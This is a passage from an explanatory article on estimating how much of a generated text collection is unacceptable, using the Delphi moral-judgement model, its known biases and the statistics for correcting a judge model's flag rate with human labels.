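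Delphi's best-known accuracy figure, 92.8%, matches the average of two human evaluations, in which crowdworkers found 91.2% of the free-form phrases and 94.3% of the yes/no phrases plausible. The developers contrast it with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples in its prompt, but that figure matches the average of two classification scores, so the two don't measure the same thing. With 30 examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8% in the human evaluation.

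All these tests favour Delphi, because the test items come from the same datasets as its training data and went through the same rewording. The developers also wrote 259 new situations, many of them with unusual contexts. Delphi's accuracy on these was 88.7%, compared with at most 75.4% for GPT-3. This is a better test of whether Delphi can generalise, although the situations were still short descriptions of everyday acts written by its own developers.

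Delphi's published accuracy also doesn't separate missed bad situations from false alarms. Always answering "not bad" would be right 66.1% of the time, so about a third of the test situations were bad. Delphi's 6.5% of errors could all be bad situations it missed, or they could all be false alarms, in which case it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of the acceptable situations. The difference matters for estimating how often a model produces bad text, because when bad text is rare, false alarms can make up most of what is flagged.

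### Choosing between possible continuations of a story

The developers also used Delphi to guide another model's writing. They took a version of GPT-2 Large that could write five-sentence stories and gave it the first sentence. For each of the remaining four sentences:

1. GPT-2 proposed five candidates.
2. Delphi scored the story so far together with each candidate. The score was the probability of a positive verdict minus the probability of a negative one.
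3. The software kept the candidate with the highest score. If several scored above 0.999, it chose one of them at random.

They did this for 100 stories and compared the results with three other methods. The first replaced Delphi with a sentiment classifier, which scores cheerful sentences higher. The second was beam search, a standard method that searches for a probable continuation. The third always takes the most probable next token, and it mostly did worse than the sentiment classifier. Three people rated each story, and higher scores are better.

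| Rating | Delphi | Sentiment classifier | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for others | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 |
| Sanctity (living in a less carnal, more noble way) | 43.7 | 39.0 | 33.7 |
| Effect on the characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 |
| Language quality | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 |

Delphi improved the moral ratings without making the language noticeably worse. Its improvement over the best alternative for each rating was statistically significant for care and for the effect on the characters, but not for fairness, loyalty or sanctity. Much of the benefit over beam search came from choosing positive sentences, since the sentiment classifier did better than beam search on every moral rating except fairness.

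These results don't show that Delphi can count unacceptable stories accurately. To choose the best of five candidates, a judge only has to rank them correctly. A judge that scored every sentence about quarrels too low could still choose well among five sentences about the same quarrel. The same bias would change a count, which depends on which side of a fixed boundary each text falls. The raters also scored how kind and fair the stories were, and a story can score low on both without being unacceptable.

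### The human-rights test

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tested whether Delphi treats groups of people equally. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every answer that denied a group a right as evidence of bias, then repeated the test with "should have the right" in place of "have the right".

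| | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% (about 105 errors) | 0.2% (about 15) |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% (about 55) | 0.1% (about 11) |

(The 1.3% in this table has no connection with the 1.3% estimate for I2D2.)

The errors were concentrated in a few categories. Delphi's error rate was 6.1% for social and economic groups, such as poor or homeless people, and 3.0% for people from particular continents or regions. It made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

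Some of the errors in the first column may not be moral errors. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" is false as a description of the world, so a model that disagrees with it may have learned a fact. The "should" wording removes this ambiguity and most of the errors.

In the "should" version, the correct answer is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. In the first version, the correct answer is yes for 31 of the 38 statements and no for the others, such as "women are held in slavery". The test can therefore reveal that Delphi treats one group worse than another, but it doesn't show how well Delphi recognises unacceptable claims, which is what a judge of generated text has to do.

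Delphi+ is a version of Delphi retrained with questions from its users. After the developers put Delphi online in October 2021, users sent it millions of questions, many of them meant to expose its prejudices. The developers selected 78,131 of these questions, most of them about race, gender and other social identities, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. They added the resulting 200,000 answers to the training data. Errors on the rights test fell by about half, while accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed almost the same. This suggests that well-chosen examples can reduce a known weakness. Because "Delphi" refers to several models, a count made with one version may not be repeatable with another.

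### American annotators and their morals

The people who labelled the Norm Bank's sources were mostly white Americans. For Social Chemistry, 89% of the 137 workers identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. For Moral Stories, 98.5% were in the United States. The developers found no such information for ETHICS.

Delphi's judgments reflect some customs of other countries, probably because of T5's original training on web text. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it calls the same greeting okay in Qatar, and it labels eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider this unclean.

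Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, looked for more general principles behind the verdicts. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Because Delphi returns only three classes, they wrote several versions of most statements and averaged the results.

On the first questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal freedom and rights, less to religion and purity, and least to community. On the second, they ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Delphi's answers fully supported giving everyone's welfare equal weight but never supported harming someone for a greater good.

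Fraser and colleagues conclude that this pattern resembles the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the group that probably supplied most of the labels. The evidence is indirect because they compared Delphi's answers with published findings about such groups rather than questioning the annotators. The questionnaires may also be unsuitable for a model. Delphi gave contradictory answers, disagreeing both that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and that such an action may be wrong.

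Fraser and colleagues also used their results to predict how Delphi would judge short scenarios, but the predictions often failed. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, although its answers about harming people for a greater good had suggested it would not. It did reject pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, along with eight other scenarios in which one person is sacrificed for others. The researchers suggest that "push him" may simply sound more violent than "pull the switch".

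### Calling odd behaviour wrong

In another test, which matters more for counting bad text, they gave Delphi 16 descriptions of strange but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as discretionary. It also judged the acts to be wrong in all five scenarios from a set about disgusting but harmless behaviour, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it.

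Sixteen cases are too few for a precise error rate, and researchers chose them because they are odd. Delphi would presumably make this mistake much less often with ordinary statements. Still, the result shows that Delphi can flag a statement because it describes something unusual, not only because it describes something immoral.

This is partly because Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions alongside moral rules in the training data, citing psychologists who doubt there is a clear line between the two. Talat and colleagues also found verdicts that concern neither morality nor convention. For "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", Delphi returns "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but not a moral judgement. Someone who wants to count cruel or hateful text would have to separate these flags from the rest by hand.

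Small changes in wording can also flip Delphi's verdict. It labels practising the drums at 12:00 or 12:15 p.m. as okay, but at 12:30 p.m. as rude. It labels torturing a cat in secret as unacceptable, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as acceptable. It labels genocide as wrong, but genocide that creates jobs as okay. Delphi also makes mistakes with idioms, such as labelling telling someone to "break a leg" as rude.

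### Confident verdicts on divisive questions

If Delphi's probabilities reflected how divided people are, a researcher could set the uncertain cases aside or count them separately. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested this with political questions. The data came from ISideWith, a website where millions of Americans have answered questions about issues such as free speech and birth control. Rystrøm turned the questions about social issues into statements, had a language model write several versions of each, and compared two quantities:

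Contention = 4a(1 − a)

Uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 3

Here *a* is the share of website users who answered yes, and the pᵢ are Delphi's probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral". Contention and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1. A question that splits people evenly has a contention of 1, and one that splits them 90 to 10 has a contention of 0.36. If Delphi gives one answer a probability of 100%, its uncertainty is 0.

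Delphi's confidence was unrelated to how much people agreed with one another about a statement. It was confident about most of the statements, including those that divided people almost evenly, so researchers can't use its probabilities to identify verdicts that many people would dispute.

Rystrøm also measured how close Delphi's answers were to those of each party's supporters:

Alignment = 1 − |share of the group answering yes − Delphi's share for yes|

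Delphi's alignment was 0.11 higher with Democrats and 0.14 lower with Republicans than with all users. This agrees with what Fraser and colleagues found using a different method, but the exact numbers are less certain because the website's users aren't a representative sample of Americans. The measure also gives higher scores to groups that are more united, because Delphi's answers are nearly always close to 100% or 0%. If Delphi answers yes with near certainty, a party in which 90% say yes will score higher than one in which 70% do, even though most people in both agree with Delphi.

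The political lean matters less for I2D2's statements about everyday things than it would for a chatbot that discusses abortion. Delphi's answers about abortion also differ between versions. Fraser and colleagues note that an early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable".

### Hateful text

A judge that counts unacceptable output should be able to recognise hate speech, even when the hatred is only implied. Delphi's developers tested it on Latent Hatred, a collection of social media posts from hate groups and their followers in which much of the hatred is implicit. After extra training on 100 labelled examples from the collection, Delphi caught 79% of the hateful posts, and 75% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 67% for a T5-11B model trained on the same 100 examples but without Delphi's moral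 training.

The moral training evidently helped, but Delphi still missed a fifth of the hateful posts, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. It would probably have done worse without the 100 examples. When the developers used examples from a different hate-speech dataset instead, it caught only 69% of the hateful posts.

ToxiGen, the paper that introduced the machine-written statements about minorities mentioned earlier, found that Delphi condemned some neutral statements merely because they mentioned a minority and accepted some hateful ones that were politely worded. Toxicity classifiers have the same two weaknesses, so low counts from both Delphi and a toxicity classifier are not two independent confirmations that a text collection is clean.

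### Do average judgements become rules?

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral judgements from text at all, and they don't think higher accuracy would solve the problem. Delphi's developers call it descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think and doesn't tell them what to do. Talat and colleagues reply that the sentence "it's wrong" is itself an instruction about how to act, and that a system that produces such sentences for any input will create and reinforce norms whatever its developers intend.

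They also argue that averaging doesn't work for morality. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that one can check, but a moral question has no such answer, and the majority view may be unjust. Much of Europe's population is prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on that population's judgements could inherit the prejudice. Societies have abandoned majority views, such as the acceptance of slavery, because people could argue against them. Nobody can argue with Delphi, and no one person is responsible for its verdicts.

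Another objection is that Delphi is given only a few words, while people's moral judgements depend on who is involved, what happened before and what else the people involved could have done. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read about them.

The developers answered some of this in the revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. They also argue that conflicting judgements can be a useful starting point. Moral philosophers usually begin with intuitions that contradict each other and work towards consistent principles by adjusting both the intuitions and the principles.

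Jiang and colleagues repeated in 2025 that their aim was descriptive. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements, and wrote that Delphi wasn't ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. They accepted that a model trained only on crowd judgements will learn the crowd's prejudices, and proposed to correct them with explicit principles.

### Combining Delphi with explicit rules

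Their hybrid version doesn't rely on a single verdict. For a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. GPT-3 rewrites the situation in several ways, and a program splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original, the rewritten versions and the parts.
3. Another model predicts likely causes and effects of the act. Rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain, use these predictions to produce more verdicts.
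4. The software marks pairs of verdicts that conflict, decides which verdicts to keep, and takes a majority vote among them.

To decide what to keep, it maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Each xᵢ is 1 if the software keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the software drops at least one verdict of the pair. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation or a rewritten version of it, and 1 for its verdicts on the parts and for the rules' verdicts. Dropping a verdict therefore subtracts its weight from the total and adds one point for each kept verdict it conflicts with. The software must drop a rule's verdict that conflicts with two or more kept verdicts, but it keeps Delphi's verdict on the whole situation despite up to three such conflicts.

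The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions collected from the public website, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank situations. It also lets users see which parts and rules led to a verdict, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can dispute one. The choice of principles is still open to dispute, and Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's only to show that the method works.

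### What changes when the task is counting

Most of this debate is about machines that give moral advice or make decisions. Estimating what share of a dataset is unacceptable is a much narrower use, and some of the objections to it are weaker because an estimate doesn't give anyone moral advice. Talat and colleagues accept that a collection like the Norm Bank might help to measure a population's moral views, if researchers check the method against established ones such as surveys.

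Their objection applies again once a developer acts on the verdicts. If the developer deletes every flagged text and trains the next model on the rest, the average opinion of a few hundred Americans restricts what that model learns to write. Publishing a percentage has a similar but milder effect, because readers may take "not morally acceptable" as a fact about the text when it is a prediction of how certain annotators would judge it.

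The lack of context also matters less here, because a generic statement has no hidden circumstances and a human judge would see the same few words as Delphi. But Delphi's training on the Norm Bank mostly covers judgments of acts, and a sentence that describes a bad act can itself be acceptable. The table shows three ways to submit an invented sentence about burglars. The verdicts are guesses based on the training data, not test results.

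| Input | What Delphi predicts | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Breaking a window to get into someone's house" | Whether people accept the act | Bad |
| "Burglars break windows to get into houses" | Whether society agrees with the claim | Yes |
| "Saying that burglars break windows to get into houses" | Whether people accept the remark | Okay |

A researcher counting unacceptable text presumably wants the third kind of verdict. The first would flag every accurate sentence about crime, and the second could flag harmless sentences because they are false. A percentage from Delphi is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the mode and the exact wording of the input.

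The developers' descriptive aim suits counting unacceptable text, because a count requires predicting what people would say, not deciding what is right. But Delphi is only partly comparable to the World Values Survey. Survey results include who was asked and how many people gave each answer. Delphi gives a confident verdict even when the public is evenly split, and it extends its annotators' opinions to sentences they never saw. To treat Delphi's count as a survey result, a researcher would have to show people a sample of the same sentences and compare their answers with Delphi's.

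The hybrid version offers little help with this task because its gains came on questions that users had written to make Delphi fail. A small language model that writes about dogs and bicycles mostly produces ordinary sentences, and the original Delphi probably judges those more accurately.

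## From the share a judge flags to the true rate

In their limitations section, Bhagavatula and colleagues write that about 1.3% of I2D2's generations "may not be morally acceptable" by Delphi's estimate, because they may be inaccurate, impossible to verify, too restrictive or toxic. They don't say how many fall under each reason, so toxic statements could make up anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 1.3%.

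Delphi returns verdicts such as "it's bad" but doesn't give reasons such as "impossible to verify". The researchers presumably made their list of reasons by reading some of the flagged statements, but they report no count.

### Details missing from the estimate

The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2023. Neither in the main text nor in the appendix do Bhagavatula and colleagues give the details that a reader would need to interpret the 1.3%:

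- **Sample size.** Thirteen flags in 1,000 statements and 13,000 in a million both give 1.3%, but the first figure is much less certain.
- **Mode and wording.** Delphi can judge an act or say whether society agrees with a claim, and the same sentence can get different verdicts.
- **Stage.** "The generations" could mean the 16 million statements from GPT-2 XL, of which 1.3% is about 208,000, or only those that the critic accepted. It could also mean the output of any of the three rounds.
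- **Human check.** Without people's labels for some of the same statements, there is no way to tell how many flags were wrong or how many bad statements Delphi missed.

Including inaccuracy among the reasons makes the 1.3% figure even harder to interpret. Crowdworkers judged just over 90% of a sample from the filtered collection to be valid. If 10% of the collection was invalid and all of Delphi's flags fell on invalid statements, Delphi flagged only 13% of them. For unfiltered text, where at least 38% of statements weren't true, the same calculation gives about 3%. So 1.3% is the share of statements that Delphi rejected, and it can't be the share with any of the four faults.

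Bhagavatula and colleagues don't rely heavily on the number. They warn that the collection may contain a few toxic or harmful statements and recommend it for research only.

### How a judge's errors change the count

A judge flags some of the unacceptable statements, in proportion to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags some of the acceptable ones, in proportion to 1 minus its specificity. Together these make up the flag rate:

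Flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the first section's invented example, 2% of the outputs are unacceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. The flag rate is therefore 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

A researcher knows the flag rate and wants the true rate. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

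Flag rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing gives:

True rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.014/0.70 = 2%, which is the correct rate. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to correct the results of disease screening. The denominator is zero if the judge flags good and bad statements equally often. The flags then carry no information about the true rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

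### What a flag rate of 1.3% could mean

Delphi's sensitivity and specificity on I2D2's statements are unknown, so we can only try several values. The last column gives the share of flags that would be correct.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | −0.7% | Not possible |
| 98.7% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.4% | 23% |
| 99.5% | 80% | 1.0% | 62% |
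| 100% | 50% | 2.6% | 100% |
| 100% | 20% | 6.5% | 100% |

A true rate can't be negative, so the values assumed in the first row don't fit the data. A judge with 98% specificity would flag about 2% of a collection with nothing wrong in it, which is more than the 1.3% Delphi flagged. Unless the sample contained unusually few false flags, Delphi's specificity on these statements must have been higher. The second row assumes a specificity just high enough to bring the estimated true rate up to zero, which would mean that every flag is false.

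The other rows are all possible. Raising the specificity from 99% to 99.5% more than doubles the estimated true rate. The last two rows show that the true rate could be several times higher than the flag rate if Delphi never flags acceptable text but misses most of what people would reject.

### Why Delphi's test accuracy doesn't settle the question

False flags can't outnumber all flags, so (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity) can be at most 1.3%, the share of statements flagged. If few statements are bad, specificity must be about 98.7% or higher. Even if 10% were bad, it would have to be at least 98.6%.

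Delphi's accuracy of 93.5% on the two-class version of its own test doesn't carry over to I2D2's statements. If its sensitivity and specificity had both been 93.5% on those statements, it would have flagged at least 6.5% of them, five times as many as it did.

The likely reason is that the acceptable items in Delphi's test are very different from those in I2D2's collection. Delphi's were mostly acts that people have moral opinions about, and many were borderline. I2D2's collection contains statements like "A friendship can last for years", which a moral judge is unlikely to flag.

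But high specificity doesn't make Delphi a good judge of this collection. A program that flags 1.3% of statements at random has a specificity of 98.7%, yet it catches only 1.3% of the bad ones. Delphi is surely better than that, but the 1.3% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much better.

The judge's sensitivity may also be lower on generic statements than on its own test, where the bad items were mostly descriptions of bad acts. Bad generic statements are more likely to be cruel advice or calmly worded stereotypes.

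Delphi's 98.0% accuracy on the yes/no test doesn't settle the question either, because it counts misses and false flags together. Half the items in that test are bad, so if all the errors were false flags, Delphi would wrongly flag 4% of the acceptable ones. On a collection where nearly everything is acceptable, it would then flag about 4% even if the true rate were close to zero. If all the errors were misses, the share it flags would be close to the true rate.

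### An antibody survey with the same problem

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive, and the researchers estimated that 2% to 4% of the county's population had been infected. Unlike Bhagavatula and colleagues, they had data on their test's errors. The test had come back positive for 2 of 401 samples known to be negative and for 178 of 197 known to be positive.

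With those error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true rate of 1.1% for the people tested. But two false positives in 401 samples are compatible with a long-run false-positive rate between about 0.1% and 1.8%. Toulis (2020) points out in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people even if none were infected.

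Toulis tested a grid of values for the false-positive rate, the sensitivity and the true rate, calculated how probable the observed results would be under each combination, and kept the combinations under which they weren't too improbable. The true rates in those combinations ranged from 0% to 2%. If the false-positive rate was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7% to 1.5%.

Four hundred known negatives were therefore too few to interpret a flag rate of 1.5%. For the same reason, checking Delphi on a few hundred harmless statements would not be enough to interpret I2D2's rate of 1.3%.

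### Sampling error and samples without flags

Sampling error adds to the judge's errors. If Delphi flagged 13 of 1,000 randomly chosen statements, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate would be about 0.8% to 2.2%. If it flagged 1,300 of 100,000, the interval would be about 1.2% to 1.4%. Both intervals estimate the share of the whole collection that Delphi would flag. Running Delphi on more statements narrows the interval but doesn't correct Delphi's errors, so the flag rate can still differ from the true rate.

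The statements also have to come from across the collection, because I2D2 produced roughly 400 for each concept, and if one concept attracts insults, many of its statements will be bad. Forty thousand statements about 100 concepts would give a much less precise estimate of the rate than 40,000 drawn at random.

Sometimes a check finds nothing bad at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen statements are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the 95% level solves

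(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample of 300 is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and a clean sample of 1,000 with up to 0.3%.

This assumes that people did the checking. If a judge model did it, 3/n is the limit for the flag rate, and the limit for the true rate is 3/n divided by the judge's sensitivity. If a judge that catches half of the bad statements flags none in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

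### Rates too low for random sampling

By the same rule, showing that a model writes a certain kind of text less than once in a million outputs takes about three million clean samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for cheaper ways to estimate such rates. The best ones used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for having done so:

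P(output) = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × hit(x), for inputs x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the input's normal probability, q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, and hit(x) is 1 if the model produces the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model insults the user only when the input contains a certain word, which normally occurs in one input in a million. A researcher makes the word occur in one input in ten, so each hit counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. If 1,000 runs produce 100 hits, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. With the word at its normal frequency, 1,000 runs would almost certainly have produced no hits.

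Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny even for small language models. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling fails if it can't find any inputs that cause the output.

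*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if one input in ten reaches the first score level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six levels, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million.

These methods would be hard to apply to toxic text. Wu and Hilton could check automatically whether a certain token was the model's most likely output, but deciding whether a whole text is toxic takes a person or a judge model. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable text in 1,000 and the true rate is one in a million, false flags will outnumber toxic texts by about 1,000 to one. A search for inputs that trigger flags will also find inputs that trigger the judge's mistakes, so a person would have to read the flagged texts. For a rate near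 1%, like I2D2's, ordinary sampling is good enough.

### When the critic and the judge miss the same statements

I2D2's estimate has another weakness if Delphi judged only statements the critic had accepted. The critic removes the bad statements it detects. If Delphi tends to detect the same ones, it is likely to miss those that remain.

Suppose there are 1,000 toxic statements, 800 of them crude insults and 200 calmly worded stereotypes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

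| | Insults | Stereotypes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Judge would flag | 760 (95%) | 40 (20%) | 800 (80%) |
| After the critic | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Judge flags | 76 (95%) | 36 (20%) | 112 (43%) |

The judge's sensitivity to each kind of statement is unchanged, but its overall sensitivity drops from 80% to 43% because the mix of statements has changed. A researcher who measured 80% on unfiltered text and used it to correct the count would estimate 112/0.8 = 140 toxic statements, when there are 260.

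I2D2's two models may have an overlap like this because both learned from mostly American crowdworkers. A false stereotype that many Americans believe could get past both. This is only a suspicion, because Bhagavatula and colleagues don't report how often the two models' errors coincide.

Other models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

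Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. A wrong answer can be tempting to everyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer seem to share an error. Either way, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues also used each company's best model to grade the others. These judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than they were, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

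Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which is the number Hossain and colleagues report.

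Using a different type of judge isn't certain to help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two decision models, a cheaper type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. These errors could come from similar training, unwritten scoring conventions, or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't separate these causes.

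### Correcting the count with human labels

To use the Rogan-Gladen formula, a researcher needs a set of statements that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their confidence interval starts from this approximate variance:

Variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀ + T² S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁] / (S₀ + S₁ − 1)²

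*F* is the flag rate among *n* judged statements and *T* is the estimated true rate. S₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ acceptable statements, and S₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ unacceptable ones. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more text, which is inexpensive, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

When bad statements are rare, *T* is small and the specificity term usually matters most. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The formula lowers this to 2.4%, but the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, because the researchers who validated the test had only 32 samples without HIV.

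The simplest interval, proposed by Rogan and Gladen, also performs poorly in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes its poor performance to its reliance on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one success and one failure to each of the two labelled groups before calculating the interval. In simulations with 200 human labels, this version contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw count almost never did.

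For rare text, it may be better to leave the judge out. A researcher could simply have people label a random sample and report the share they reject. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected count is more precise than this, given the same number of human labels and unlimited text for the judge. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, their condition for large samples is equivalent to

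q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ T(1 − T)

A judge has to reach about 85% on both measures when the true rate is 50%, and 99% when the true rate is 1%. None of the seven judges tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to combine the two kinds of label is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It uses the judge's flag rate on the whole collection and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample:

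True rate ≈ λ × (flag rate, whole collection) + (people's rejection rate, sample) − λ × (flag rate, sample)

Suppose Delphi flags 1.3% of a million statements. In a random sample of 2,000, people reject 22 (1.1%) and Delphi flags 25 (1.25%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.3% + 1.1% − 1.25% = 1.15%. Delphi flags a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the full collection, so the method raises the human figure from 1.1% to 1.15%.

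*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate has no systematic error for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, so a well-chosen λ should do no worse than human labels alone. For a judge with 99.5% specificity and 80% sensitivity and a true rate of 1%, the best λ roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of human labels would.

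Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the share of bad statements differs between the labelled sample and the collection. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works in that case, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

That condition often fails when researchers apply error rates measured on one model's output to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured each judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one case, using the same error rates for both models led the corrected comparison to rank the wrong model higher with high confidence.

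Fiedler recommends measuring this score separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. I2D2's generator changed with each round of retraining, so a researcher following this advice would have to remeasure Delphi's errors for every round.

The score alone isn't enough to choose a judge for rare text. A judge with 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity scores 0.78, while one with 100% specificity and 50% sensitivity scores 0.50. Yet at a true rate of 1%, the second judge's corrected count is much more precise by the variance formula, because that judge produces no false flags.

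### A labelling plan for a million statements

Random samples contain few bad statements, so it helps to label extra flagged ones. Suppose a developer has a million statements that passed the critic and can afford to have people label 3,000 of them:

1. Choose Delphi's mode and the exact wording of the input, then run it on all million statements. Suppose it flags 13,000.
2. Draw 500 statements at random from the flagged ones and 2,500 from the rest.
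3. Mix them and have three people label each one without seeing Delphi's verdict. Ask for the reason as well as the verdict, with separate options for toxic, cruel, false and unverifiable.
4. Calculate the share that people reject in each group and multiply it by the size of the group.

These are invented results:

| | Statements | Labelled | People reject | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
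| Flagged | 13,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 7,800 |
| Not flagged | 987,000 | 2,500 | 5 (0.2%) | 1,974 |
| Together | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 305 | 9,774 |

The true rate is about 0.98%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about 29 bad statements and give a wider interval, 0.7% to 1.4%. Without the weighting in step 4, the estimate would be 305 out of 3,000, or about 10%, which is ten times too high because the developer deliberately labelled so many flagged statements.

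The plan also measures Delphi's errors on this collection. Delphi's specificity is about 99.5%. Its sensitivity is about 80%, but could be anywhere from 63% to 92%, because that estimate depends on only five statements that Delphi missed. About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, so most further labels should go there.

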